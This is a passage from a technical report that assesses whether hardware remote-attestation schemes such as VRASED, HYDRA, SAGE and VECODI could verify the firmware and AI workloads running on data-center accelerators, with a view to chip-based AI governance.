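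Newer hardware is much the same. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network chip, which both use SPDM 1.1, a version that predates NIST's post-quantum standards. SPDM didn't support ML-DSA until version 1.4, in 2025, so these chips would need a newer version to offer ML-DSA in a standard way.

### Symmetric DICE

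The Trusted Computing Group published a symmetric form of DICE in 2020, for devices without public-key cryptography. The device derives its secrets in stages as before, but it doesn't turn the last one into a key pair. It uses the secret, or a key derived from it, to compute a MAC over the verifier's challenge:

tag = HMAC(S₄, challenge).

With SHA-256, the key and the tag are 32 bytes each. The device doesn't have to send a hash of its firmware, since only the right firmware on the right chip could have received S₄. The verifier needs a matching key for each combination of chip and firmware release. Either the manufacturer calculates these keys from its record of the UDS, or someone registers the new key after every update.

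The method has much in common with Caliptra. Caliptra's chain from the UDS to S₄ is entirely symmetric, and the chip uses public-key cryptography only to create key pairs and sign with them. The ROM also has commands that derive a device-specific key and compute an HMAC with it. However, that key stays the same across firmware updates, so it identifies the chip but not the firmware it runs.

Symmetric DICE also protects less than VRASED does after start-up. VRASED never gives K to the software it measures, and it reads the memory again for each challenge. In symmetric DICE, the measured firmware holds the key. Malware that exploits a vulnerability in running firmware can copy S₄ and keep answering challenges correctly, even after a restart, until an update changes the hash.

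### The options compared

The table gives the sizes in bytes. In the last two rows, the verifier's key is secret.

| Method | Verifier's key | Signature or tag | What it authenticates | In shipping accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve P-384 | 96 | 96 | Chip identity and signed measurements | Yes, elliptic-curve signatures are NVIDIA's current method |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Chip identity and signed measurements | None known; included in the Caliptra 2.1 design |
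| LMS | 48 | 1,620 | Firmware and reference values | None known; included in the Caliptra 2.1 design |
| SPDM pre-shared key | Typically 32 or 48 | 48 | The session, and measurements sent within it | None known |
| Symmetric DICE | 32 | 32 | The chip and the firmware it started with | None known |

For most accelerators, ML-DSA looks like the better choice. It adds little overhead in a data center, works with the existing certificates, and lets any number of parties check the same report without holding a secret they could use to forge it. The symmetric methods have the narrower advantage of relying on older, simpler cryptography, which would matter to a government worried about a future attack on lattices.

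Switching the reports to HMAC would replace the device identity key, the attestation key and the certificates above them, but the GPU would still load firmware with a forged RSA signature, and the verifier would still accept forged reference values. LMS signatures could protect both the firmware and the reference values, since NVIDIA signs them itself and rarely needs a new signature. A symmetric design for accelerators would probably still include public-key signatures, but the GPU would only have to check them at start-up, not produce them.

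## Whether the security argument holds for accelerator firmware

A MAC from an accelerator is only as trustworthy as its key and the code that computes it are well protected. VRASED comes with a proof that it protects both, but the proof applies only to chips that satisfy seven axioms. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues chose those axioms for single-core microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory. NVIDIA's H100 has three security controllers, many compute units and 80 GB of memory.

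An engineer could treat the whole accelerator as the prover and apply VRASED's rules to every part of it. Alternatively, the engineer could apply the rules only to a small security processor inside the accelerator, such as the H100's FSP or a Caliptra block, which then reports on everything else.

| Axiom | Whole accelerator | Security processor alone |
|---|---|---|
| A1: PC holds the address of the current instruction | False. Many processors run at once, each with its own program counter | Probably true. There is one core, though a pipelined core works on several instructions at a time |
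| A2: Daddr, Ren and Wen show every memory access | False. Many accesses happen at once, through caches and address translation | Probably true for private memory without a cache |
| A3: DMAaddr and DMAen show every DMA access | False. Several engines move data independently | True only if the chip's other engines cannot reach the private memory |
| A4: A reset clears all registers, and software cannot change how resets work | Doubtful. Closed firmware seems to do part of the clearing | Not automatic, but the chip maker can build it in |
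| A5: irq shows every interrupt | False. Each processor has its own interrupts | Probably true, if the signal also covers exceptions and debugging |
| A6: A function leaves nothing behind in registers | Unknown, because the firmware is closed | False for ordinary compiled code, but easy to fix |
| A7: The compiled HMAC code matches the verified C code | Unknown, because the firmware is closed | Unproved, but suitable tools exist |

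The conclusions about the whole accelerator rely on the details of the H100 that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructed. The conclusions about the security processor assume that it is a simple RISC-V core, because all three of the H100's controllers use the RISC-V instruction set.

### Many processors and many ways into memory

VRASED's rule for access to the key K compares one program counter with the bounds of the attestation routine. If the circuit monitored only the processor that runs the routine, a program on any other processor could read K undetected. The chip maker can prevent this fairly easily by putting K in a memory wired to only one processor.

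Keeping the measured memory from changing is harder. On an MSP430, the routine occupies the only core and the pause rule stops DMA, so nothing can write to the attested region. On a GPU, a program on a compute unit could move malware around while another processor reads the memory. Stopping every other processor would prevent this but would also stop the customer's work.

A narrower rule would block only writes to the attested region. Let n be the number of components that can write to memory, and let Wᵢ and Aᵢ be the write signal and the address of component i. For every i from 1 to n, the rule is

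G { (PC ∈ CR) ∧ Wᵢ ∧ (Aᵢ ∈ AR) → reset }.

A model checker could confirm that a circuit obeys all n rules, but not that the list of components is complete, and malware could escape detection if even one were missing. The H100 has eight logical copy engines that transfer memory by DMA. The GSP does too, and SEC2 fetches data from the host and decrypts it into the GPU's memory. Nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether other components can also access memory.

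Caches cause a further problem because a processor may keep a changed byte in its cache before writing it to main memory. The routine could then read the old byte and produce a valid tag while the processor was using the new one. No write would reach the attested region during the measurement, so the rule would not catch this. The chip would have to empty its caches before the measurement.

A security processor with its own small memory avoids most of these difficulties, as long as nothing outside can reach that memory. A firmware bug can undermine this condition. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges or the bus address in the command, so an attacker could use them to make arbitrary DMA transfers. Hardware rules like VRASED's would keep such transfers away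 from K even with this bug.

### Interrupts, resets and the compiler

VRASED resets the chip whenever software breaks a rule. A reset only restarts a meter, but on an accelerator it could abort a job running across thousands of chips, and a hostile tenant could trigger it on purpose. The H100 responds more mildly, returning zeros when the host reads most hidden registers and raising a memory fault when a compute engine tries to leave protected memory. Such responses suit an accelerator better, but they would need a new security proof. When Sancus was repaired, switching from resets to exceptions exposed an error in the security proof, which suggests that the new proof would need some care.

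According to NVIDIA's patents, the H100's SEC2 can also trigger a soft reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the memory becomes visible to the host. This has a similar purpose to A4, but A4 requires the hardware to handle resets by itself. SEC2 runs closed firmware, so the guarantee would depend on that firmware being correct.

A4 needs some extra hardware on a small RISC-V core. The RISC-V standard leaves most registers undefined after a reset and lets the chip maker choose the address where execution begins. VRASED assumes that all registers are zero, and its reset-length rule waits for the program counter to reach zero. A designer would have to add circuitry to clear the registers and replace the zero in the rule with the real starting address. The security processor must also keep its earlier measurements if it resets while the rest of the accelerator keeps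 running.

Banning interrupts is a small burden on a security processor, because it has little to measure. The H100's report has 64 measurements, which total 3,072 bytes if each is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. Even at VRASED's rate of 880 cycles per byte, a MAC over them would take about 2.7 million cycles, or less than 3 milliseconds at 1 GHz.

A6 is false for ordinary RISC-V code. The usual calling convention lets a function return without clearing the 15 registers that hold arguments and temporary values, so parts of K could remain in them. A few instructions at the end of the routine would clear these registers.

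A7 is easier to support than it was on the MSP430, because the verified compiler CompCert can produce RISC-V code. CompCert compiles C, so it could handle VRASED's routine but not Caliptra's firmware, which is in Rust. Alternatively, checking the machine code itself makes it unnecessary to trust the compiler. Rosemeyer (2025) used hardware model checking to prove safety properties of binary code running on a formal model of a RISC-V processor. That code was a small part of a real-time operating system, though, and a complete HMAC computation would probably be much harder to check.

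### The chain that links the security processor to everything else

If the security processor satisfies all seven axioms, VRASED's theorem guarantees that other software cannot read K and that each tag is correct for the bytes the routine read. If those bytes are a list of firmware hashes, the theorem guarantees that nobody altered the list while the routine was running, but not that the hashes describe the running firmware.

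That depends on a chain, which engineers call *measured boot*:

1. Code in ROM hashes the first firmware stage, records the hash and starts that stage.
2. The first stage hashes the second, adds the hash to the record and starts it.
3. Each later stage does the same for the next.

A hash in the record is reliable only if every earlier stage ran correctly. In Caliptra, the first firmware stage derives the runtime firmware's secret, S₄, using a hash of that firmware. An attacker who took over the first stage could compute S₄ from the hash of the genuine runtime firmware, then start a different program and give it S₄, and the verifier would conclude that the genuine firmware was running.

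The chain also fails if someone can change a stage after it is checked but before it runs. On the H100, the driver places the GSP's firmware in system memory that the host can modify. FSP copies the first part into the GPU and then checks its signature, and that part copies and checks the main program in the same order. If the check came first, the host could swap the firmware before it was copied.

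The recorded hashes don't change after start-up, even if malware takes over the firmware. The GSP's main program has a large interface that malware could attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* decodes 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to this program. It also finds that a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop commands, because the queues' position markers are not encrypted.

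The security processor could detect some of these attacks by rereading the GSP's code for every challenge, as VRASED does with the attested region. This seems the most promising way to extend VRASED to an accelerator, because firmware code rarely changes while it runs and is far smaller than the GPU's memory. The chip would still need to enforce the write rule for every component that can reach the code, and the check would miss malware that changed only data.

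There is good evidence that real chains contain flaws. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to examine three open-source projects: Caliptra, OpenTitan (a security chip that ships in Chromebooks) and OpenPRoT (firmware for chips that check the other components of a server). The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware. That firmware handles more than 100 commands, whereas VRASED's routine does one job.

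Not all 64 would let an attacker in, because the count includes missing safeguards that matter only in combination with another attack. There are probably more to find, because 16 of the 25 issues found across five scans with the same model appeared in only one scan. A manufacturer can fix the runtime firmware with an update, but a flaw in the ROM or the circuit remains for the life of the chip.

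### HYDRA as a test of scaling

*HYDRA*, by Eldefrawy, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, is the best evidence on how the approach works on larger processors. It replaces most of SMART's special hardware with the seL4 microkernel, which strictly limits what each program can access.

1. Code in ROM checks a public-key signature on seL4 and starts it.
2. seL4 checks the hash of the attestation program and starts it as the first process, with the highest priority and control of all remaining memory.
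3. The attestation program starts all other programs at a lower priority and gives them no access to its own memory, which contains K.
4. When a valid request arrives, it maps the target program's memory into its own address space and computes a MAC over it.

Machine-checked proofs show that seL4 enforces access rights correctly, and they extend to its binary code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The complete prototype has 105,360 lines of C, including the network software and supporting libraries, but the verified kernel has only 9,142. The designers argue the rest of the security case informally. They argue that the unverified network software can at worst cause a denial of service, provided that the hardware restricts which memory the network controller can reach.

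The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware follows its specification and that the start-up code, some assembly code, and the handling of caches and address translation are correct. DMA must be off or trusted, and there must be no timing channels. HYDRA therefore needs less trust in the compiler than VRASED, but more in the hardware and in DMA, for which VRASED has explicit rules.

HYDRA relies on priority to keep the measurement uninterrupted. Priority prevents other programs from taking over the same core, but it would not stop a program on another core from changing the memory. HYDRA's argument therefore holds only if a single core is active, and it does not solve the main problem with treating a whole accelerator as the prover.

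Its key storage would also be a weakness on an accelerator. The key, K, is part of the attestation program, which the prototype keeps in ordinary flash memory, so an owner who could read the flash chip would have K. An attacker with a quantum computer could also get K by forging the signature that protects start-up and running a modified kernel that reveals it.

| Memory measured | Processor speed | Time | What the time covers |
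|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB | 1 GHz | 0.53 ms | Whole attestation |
| 1 MB | 1 GHz | 58 ms | Whole attestation |
| 10 MB | 1 GHz | Under 500 ms | Apparently the MAC only |
| 10 MB | 2.1 GHz | Under 200 ms | The MAC only |

At 1 GHz, mapping the memory takes about 9 milliseconds per megabyte, so a complete attestation of 10 MB probably takes nearly 0.6 seconds, or about 55 cycles per byte. This is a sixteenth of VRASED's figure. HYDRA's processors are more capable than an MSP430, and its fastest results used lighter MACs than HMAC.

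These speeds would be fast enough to check several megabytes of firmware every hour. The designers also tested with up to 20 additional programs, but they gave every program the same priority, which switches off the protection against interruption. That test therefore does not show how the secure configuration performs under load.

### An owner who holds the device

SMART, VRASED and HYDRA all assume that the attacker is malware or someone on the network. If a government wants to know what an accelerator is running, the likely attacker is the company or state that owns it. The owner can open the case, attach instruments and practise the attack on spare chips.

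NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing assumes that the attacker controls the server and may intercept traffic to the GPU, install different firmware or unplug the GPU. It excludes opening the chip package to probe the connections inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This exclusion is reasonable for protecting a cloud customer's data, but less convincing when the attacker owns 10,000 GPUs and can afford to ruin a few while learning how to extract a key.

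VRASED's proof does not cover *fault injection*, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example with a brief drop in voltage, to make it malfunction. The model checker examined every state the circuit can reach in normal operation, but a fault can put the circuit in other states. All of VRASED's protections act through one reset signal, so suppressing that signal at the right moment might let malware read part of K.

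OpenTitan's start-up code guards against fault-injection attacks by repeating important checks and representing true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. The two values differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit cannot turn false into true. A version of VRASED for accelerators would need similar redundancy in its circuit. Since the circuit is small, a model checker could probably also verify that no single flipped bit defeats it.

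Researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks that undermine the attestation of server processors. Signatures would not solve this problem, because an owner who extracts a private signing key can forge reports just as well as one who extracts K.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the goal should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, not hardware that nobody can break into. This is more realistic, but a valid tag then proves less, because an owner who has extracted K can answer every challenge correctly from a laptop. The verifier would learn of the extraction only when an inspector visited and found the damaged chip, so remote attestation would also require physical inspection.

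### Three proposals for governing chips

Verifying a chip's location requires the least from attestation. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

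Location checks require that the key exists only inside the chip, because an owner who had copied it could answer from a computer near the server. VRASED's hardware rules would stop malware from copying the key, but the owner could still try a physical attack. Location checks do not require the chip to measure its software.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers adding a device beside existing accelerators for this purpose. It estimates that developing the device would take one to two years, and mass-producing and installing it another year. Inspectors would first have to find each chip and then get temporary access to it.

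Licensing is more demanding because attestation has to report how much computation the licensed model used. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a governing body signs a licence that names a model, a computing budget and a time window, and the chip enforces the limit without a connection to that body. Attestation can count operations, tokens or running time, but it can't establish whether the result was harmful.

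A count is only as reliable as the firmware that reports it. The H100 already has operation counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the firmware. A regulator would need to know that the firmware was genuine throughout the licence period, and start-up hashes alone cannot show that.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the most demanding design, a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the accelerator and a separate *guarantee processor*. This processor would monitor the data going in and out, and could enforce rules set by anyone from the owner to a group of states. It could support claims about how much computation a training run used, or show that certain operations did not take place. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and the whole design would have to be open source so that every party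 could inspect it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this approach as needing further research and notes that high physical security could take several years. The approach suits VRASED's rules because the guarantee processor would be a small, separate computer with a public design, and its enclosure would address the physical attacks that VRASED excludes. The proof would still cover only the key and the measuring code, not the much larger program that interprets what the accelerator is doing.

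### What limits verification now

VRASED's designers did not verify the processor itself, but others have since proved many properties of small processors. One example is CHERIoT-Ibex, a RISC-V core with extra memory protection. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* reports a proof that, for any sequence of instructions, the core performs the memory operations that its formal specification requires.

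The chip-design organisation lowRISC also published a version for Ibex, the main processor core in OpenTitan. As Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* explains, the proofs hold for runs of any length, while many hardware proofs cover only a limited number of steps.

A similar proof for an accelerator's security processor would turn much of A2 from an assumption into a theorem. A designer would still have to show that the monitoring circuit receives accurate signals. Proving that the memory operations are correct also does not rule out timing leaks like those the 2022 attacks exploited.

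Verification of the rest of these commercial designs is less complete.

- Rizzo and Oberg, in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*, report that a commercial security-analysis tool led to improvements in selected OpenTitan blocks. Ordinary functional tests can miss such problems.
- Søndergaard and Jensen (2021), in *Formally Verifying the Correctness and Safety of OpenTitan Boot Code using CBMC*, applied a model checker to OpenTitan's first boot stage. They checked C code that they had helped to write to match that stage, so the result does not automatically apply to the code OpenTitan ships.
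- For Caliptra's processor core, CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification* describes testing by simulation, which covers only the programs that the testers run.

Until recently, the labor of writing proofs was a major obstacle. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. AI agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof, which took 30 hours according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

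AI agents have also done this kind of work on hardware. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a small group of agents that produced a verified compiler, a verified program for running several tasks at once, and a RISC-V chip design ready for manufacture. The work took five weeks using consumer AI subscriptions. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so others might need longer.

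Only part of the chip's design is formally proved. In the version first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from designs that a proof checker had verified, and agents wrote the rest as ordinary hardware code. Two links between the specification and the final circuit rely on a different kind of automated check, because no public tool can import general Verilog code into the proof checker.

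A security proof for accelerator firmware needs the right specification, and making proofs easier to write does not provide one. Hickey makes the general point that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on what it says for centuries. Nobody has a comparable statement of what secure accelerator firmware must do, and writing one would mean deciding what each of the GSP's 1,588 command types may change. More labor would also not make VRASED's theorem apply to a whole accelerator, because several of its axioms are false there.

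Outsiders also need access to a design to verify it. The code for Caliptra and OpenTitan is public, so anyone could write proofs about them now, but only NVIDIA could do so for the FSP, the GSP or SEC2. If NVIDIA published a proof but not the design, a foreign government could not tell whether the proof described the chips it had bought. Even if the design were public, inspectors would have to check that the finished chips matched it, probably by taking some apart.

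## Whether the method can attest an AI workload

A regulator with a valid report on an accelerator's firmware does not know what the accelerator is computing, because the same genuine firmware can serve a chatbot or train a new model. Suppose a company has registered one model with the regulator and promised to run only that model on a particular H100. The regulator might ask five questions about the job, and the table lists what a keyed measurement of memory, such as VRASED's tag, contributes to each answer. A model's weights are the numbers set during training.

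| Question | What the measurement shows | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which program does the memory hold? | The program at the time of the measurement | The expected program or its hash |
| Which weights does it hold? | The weights at the time of the measurement | The expected weights or their hash |
| Did the program run with those weights? | Nothing | A proof of execution |
| On what data did it run? | Only data that is still in memory | A proof that also covers inputs and outputs |
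| For how long did it run? | Nothing | A trusted clock or counter |

The regulator can use the measurement to answer only the first two questions, and only for the attested region. To rule out a second, unregistered model, the regulator would need the region to include memory that the registered job doesn't use. The regulator couldn't predict what that memory contained unless the accelerator first filled it with values that both sides could compute.

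Evidence about which chip the company is using doesn't help attest the workload either. Alpay and Alpay's timing method measured an average memory delay of about 350.5 clock cycles on one GPU, whether programs had reserved 80 or 90 GB. This stability is useful for recognising a GPU, but it also means that the timings can't be used to learn anything about the AI model running on it.

### Reading 80 GB

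At the rate of about 880 cycles per byte that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues measured for VRASED, the H100's 80 GB would take

80 × 10⁹ bytes × 880 cycles per byte ≈ 7 × 10¹³ cycles.

The table compares this with faster methods.

| Method | Time for 80 GB |
|---|---|
| VRASED at 8 MHz | 102 days |
| VRASED's rate at 1 GHz | 19.5 hours |
| ERASMUS's rate on a 1 GHz board | 38 minutes |
| A hash circuit that takes one byte per cycle at 1 GHz | 80 seconds |
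| Reading the memory at full speed, without hashing | 0.024 seconds |

The ERASMUS figure is scaled up from the 285.6 milliseconds that Carpent and colleagues measured for 10 MB. The hash circuit is a realistic design for SHA-256, which runs 64 rounds on each 64-byte block of data. A circuit that completes one round per cycle therefore processes one byte per cycle on average.

The last row is a lower limit for any measurement that reads the whole memory. NVIDIA gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second, so reading all 80 GB takes at least about 24 milliseconds. A separate device reading the memory over the GPU's connection to the host would need at least 0.6 seconds, since NVIDIA lists that connection at 128 GB per second.

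The weights are also easier to measure from inside the GPU because they are not encrypted there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them.

Matching the memory's full speed would take about 3,350 of the hash circuits running in parallel. They could not split a single HMAC computation between them, because SHA-256 needs each block's result before it can start the next.

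### A tree of hashes

A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, removes this restriction. The accelerator divides its memory into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any byte in any block changes the root. If R is the root, the accelerator can answer a challenge with

tag = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), R).

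Dividing 80 GB of memory into 1 MB blocks gives 80,000 block hashes and a tree 17 levels high. A thousand hash circuits would each process 80 blocks at one millisecond per block, so hashing the whole memory would take about 80 milliseconds. Combining the hashes adds little time, because each pair is only 64 bytes long.

The tree also makes partial measurement possible. If one block changes, the accelerator rehashes that block and recomputes the 17 hashes above it, which takes about a millisecond. To show that a particular block belongs to a known root, it sends only the block's hash and 17 others, 576 bytes in all.

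Software already hashes models this way on GPUs. *Sentry* (2025) describes several ways to do it. The simplest first copies all the weights into one continuous block, which doubles the memory required, so it can't be used for a model that fills more than half the GPU's memory. Another hashes every layer in parallel and combines the results. *Sentry* also describes a *lattice hash*, which gives the same result whatever order the block hashes are combined in. Each block's hash includes the block's position, so an attacker can't swap blocks unnoticed.

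*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also builds hash trees on the accelerator that holds the weights, for model pieces of several gigabytes each. It relies on Intel TDX, which isolates virtual machines from the host, to protect the checking process.

Using a hash tree for speed makes the root of trust larger. VRASED's root of trust has one routine on one core. A hash tree adds either thousands of circuits or a program that runs on the same ordinary GPU compute units as a customer's programs. If the accelerator keeps old block hashes to save time, it has to protect them too, because malware could otherwise change a block and leave its old hash in place. The chip also needs a reliable signal that a block has changed. VRASED's verified HMAC code would cover only the final step, computing the tag over R.

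Checking a random sample of layers takes even less computation. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for language models on users' own devices, a trusted environment picks a few layers at random and checks only those. If an attacker has altered one layer of an 80-layer model and each check covers eight layers, a single check has a 10% chance of including the altered layer, and it would take 44 checks to raise that chance to 99%. Sampling therefore works well against changes that last or that affect many layers, but a brief change to one layer would probably go undetected.

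### Memory that changes during the job

VRASED doesn't allow interrupts or DMA during a measurement, so that the attested region can't change. If an accelerator took 80 seconds to measure its memory, its job would have to stop for that long. Hourly measurements would take up about 2% of the accelerator's time. In a training job spread over thousands of accelerators, all of them would have to pause together, because each one regularly waits for results from the others.

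Much of this is unnecessary for a model that is answering users, because its weights stay the same while it runs. Its working data changes, including the stored record of each conversation, but the regulator couldn't predict that data anyway. The chip could lock the weights against writing and measure them while the job continued, much as TyTAN measures programs with interrupts enabled. A hash circuit reading 1 GB per second would use only 0.03% of the H100's memory bandwidth. The lock would have to cover every component that can write to the weights, which is difficult to establish on a GPU.

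Training is harder to attest because it changes the weights at every step. If a measurement took 80 seconds and a step took five, the hash would mix weights from 16 steps and match no version of the model. Measuring a saved copy of the weights, which training programs make regularly in case of a crash, would avoid this.

But nobody would have a reference value for the copy, since the weights are new. The hash would only commit the company to particular weights. The regulator could later ask for two successive copies and repeat some of the training between them, if the company also provided the data and the program.

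### What a measurement at load time misses

The simplest way to avoid interrupting a job is to measure the weights once, before it starts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this for a model in a protected environment, hashing the weights at startup and including that same hash in the signed evidence for every answer.

The hash remains accurate only as long as nothing changes the weights afterwards. Suppose the company's accelerator loads and hashes the registered weights at 9:00, and at 9:05 someone uses a software flaw to replace them. Every later report would still contain the hash from 9:00, even if it answered a new challenge. This time-of-check gap could last for weeks on a server that rarely restarts.

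An attacker can also change a model's behaviour without altering the measured weights, by adding a small set of extra weights called an *adapter*. *AttestLLM* lists this among the attacks it has to prevent, and prevents it by monitoring the memory that the operating system assigns to the model's program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes its own adapter in the startup hash, but that doesn't by itself stop the program from loading another one later. The regulator would also have to check that the measured program can't load adapters.

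Load-time measurement also doesn't cover inputs, which arrive later. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* therefore adds a second kind of evidence that ties the model, its inputs and its standing instructions to the output. The scheme publishes only hashes of private values, and the paper states that these reveal nothing about the originals. That claim is reasonable for billions of weights, but anyone could guess a short input, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret random value to each input before hashing it would prevent this.

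### The verifier would need the weights

The verifier needs the full expected contents of memory, M, to recompute VRASED's tag. For an electricity meter, M is a 4 KB program that the utility already has, but for the registered model it includes the weights, which may be the company's most valuable secret. The regulator would have to hold a complete copy of the weights, and anyone who broke into its server could steal them.

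The regulator would also have to repeat the work for every accelerator, because each has its own key. If one hash circuit takes 80 seconds to process an accelerator's 80 GB, it would need more than nine days to check 10,000 accelerators.

Both problems largely disappear if the accelerator hashes the memory first and then authenticates the hash:

tag = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), H(M)).

ERASMUS already uses a similar form for its stored records. With a hash tree, the root R replaces H(M). The regulator needs only the 32-byte hash of the registered weights, and checking each accelerator takes microseconds.

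The change has several consequences for security:

- The hash function must resist collisions. If the company could find two sets of weights with the same hash, it could register one and run the other. HMAC over the raw memory doesn't have this weakness, because the company can't search for collisions without knowing the key. SMART's choice of SHA-1 would therefore be much more dangerous here, while nobody knows a practical way to find collisions in SHA-256.
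- Trusted code has to compute the hash. H(M) involves neither the key nor the challenge, so ordinary software could simply supply the registered hash, whatever the memory held.
- VRASED's proof would need an extra assumption about collisions. If separate circuits did the hashing, it would also need a new argument that they read the right memory.

Someone also has to establish what the registered hash represents. A matching hash shows that the accelerator holds the weights that were originally hashed, but not that those weights are safe or belong to the model the company described. An inspector could test the model on the company's premises, compute the hash there, and take away only the hash.

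The same model can have many hashes. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 GB and has to be split across at least two H100s. Splitting it differently, or rounding the weights to one byte each, changes the memory contents and therefore the hashes. Hashing each layer separately makes the result less dependent on the split, but rounding still changes every hash. The regulator would also need a new reference value after any further training, even if the model's behavior barely changed.

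### SAGE: checking a program on a GPU

*SAGE* comes closest to attesting a program on a data-center GPU without a key stored in the chip. It runs on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. A trusted program in an SGX enclave on the host times a checksum routine on the GPU. The checksum covers a 524,288-byte buffer containing the routine itself and random filler, but not the GPU's main memory. The timed checksum is meant to show that the genuine routine is running and that nothing else is using the GPU.

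The routine then does the work that concerns the user's program:

1. It agrees on a shared key with the enclave.
2. It computes H(r ‖ code), where r is a random value from the enclave and code is the user's program, and returns the result.
3. If the hash is correct, the enclave sends the program's data, authenticated with the shared key and encrypted if necessary.
4. The routine calls the user's program directly, so malware has no chance to start a different one in between.

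This check identifies the program the GPU holds and gives good evidence that the program started. The enclave could send the weights through the same authenticated channel, so identifying the weights it sent would not require measuring them afterwards. But the check has to be repeated from the start for the next program.

The timing test leaves very little room for error. The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs, and *SAGE* rejects any run longer than 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction in the routine's main loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, failing the test by only 0.2 milliseconds.

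That result also comes from a version without *self-modifying code*, in which the routine rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. *SAGE* needs self-modifying code to stop malware from running an altered routine while computing the checksum over a clean copy. With it, the routine reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, leaving capacity that malware could use. Another version reached full speed, but the host needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check each answer, which *SAGE* calls impractical.

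The checksum also reads its buffer at random, so it can miss a location. *SAGE* gives the probability of missing any particular location as 0.082 and calls it negligible, but its formula gives about 0.15. Neither probability is negligible for a single run, but repeated runs with new challenges would reduce the risk quickly.

The check does not measurably slow the user's program once it is running, but it takes a long time compared with a short job. The check took about 757 million cycles before a large matrix multiplication that took 215 million cycles. *SAGE* tested only matrix multiplications and leaves libraries such as TensorFlow, which split computation between the CPU and GPU, to future work. The root of trust also includes the GPU's driver, even though the enclave does not protect it.

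*SAGE* isn't fully resistant to quantum computers either, because the enclave and the GPU create their shared key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. A remote verifier would also have to trust the enclave's own attestation, which Intel's processors provide with public-key signatures.

### VECODI: proving that a model ran

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves that a model ran and produced a particular result. It does this on a 110 MHz Arm microcontroller with TrustZone-M, using a small (76 KB) image-recognition model.

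The obvious approach would be to run the model inside TrustZone-M's trusted half, but then a bug in the AI software could expose the chip's keys. VECODI runs it in the ordinary half instead and temporarily shuts out all other software:

1. Trusted code hashes the program and the unencrypted part of the model, and compares the result with a stored value. It decrypts the rest of the model and locks all of it against ordinary software.
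2. When a request arrives, the trusted code checks the request's signature and counter, disables interrupts, unlocks the memory and starts the program.
3. The program reads an image from the camera and runs the model on it.
4. The trusted code locks the memory again and signs a statement that covers the program, the model, the counter, the settings in the request and the result.

VECODI measures the model once and then relies on the lock, so it doesn't have to hash the model for every image. The verifier learns that the image came from the device's own camera but never sees the image. The counter also limits how many times a user may run the model, which partly answers how much the model ran.

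One run took 1,161.76 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,160.93 without it, an overhead of 0.83 milliseconds or 0.07%. These times exclude the 230.38 milliseconds needed to sign the result. Kiri and colleagues leave out the signature because their comparison version would also need one. A signed proof adds about 20% to the time needed to run the model alone.

A MAC would remove nearly all of that overhead. In the SMARM experiments, an Arm chip running at the same speed measured 1,024 bytes in about a millisecond, and the statement could be shorter than 1,024 bytes if it contained hashes. Kiri and colleagues discuss this option but chose signatures, because a MAC would require a trusted verifier. As a workaround, they suggest letting the model's provider check every proof and answer questions from everyone else. This would not suit the regulator, because the provider is the company the regulator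 is checking.

VECODI's most useful lesson for accelerators is probably that little of the software has to be trusted. Its trusted code has 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 for a version that runs the model in the trusted half. Data-center AI software is far larger and changes often, so keeping it out of the root of trust would matter even more there.

The rest of the design would be hard to scale up. An H100's memory is about a million times the size of VECODI's model. VECODI also runs one program on one core with interrupts off, while a data-center GPU works on many users' requests at once and relies on DMA to move data. Kiri and colleagues suggest processing several inputs in one run and allowing interrupts if their handlers are also measured, but have built neither extension.

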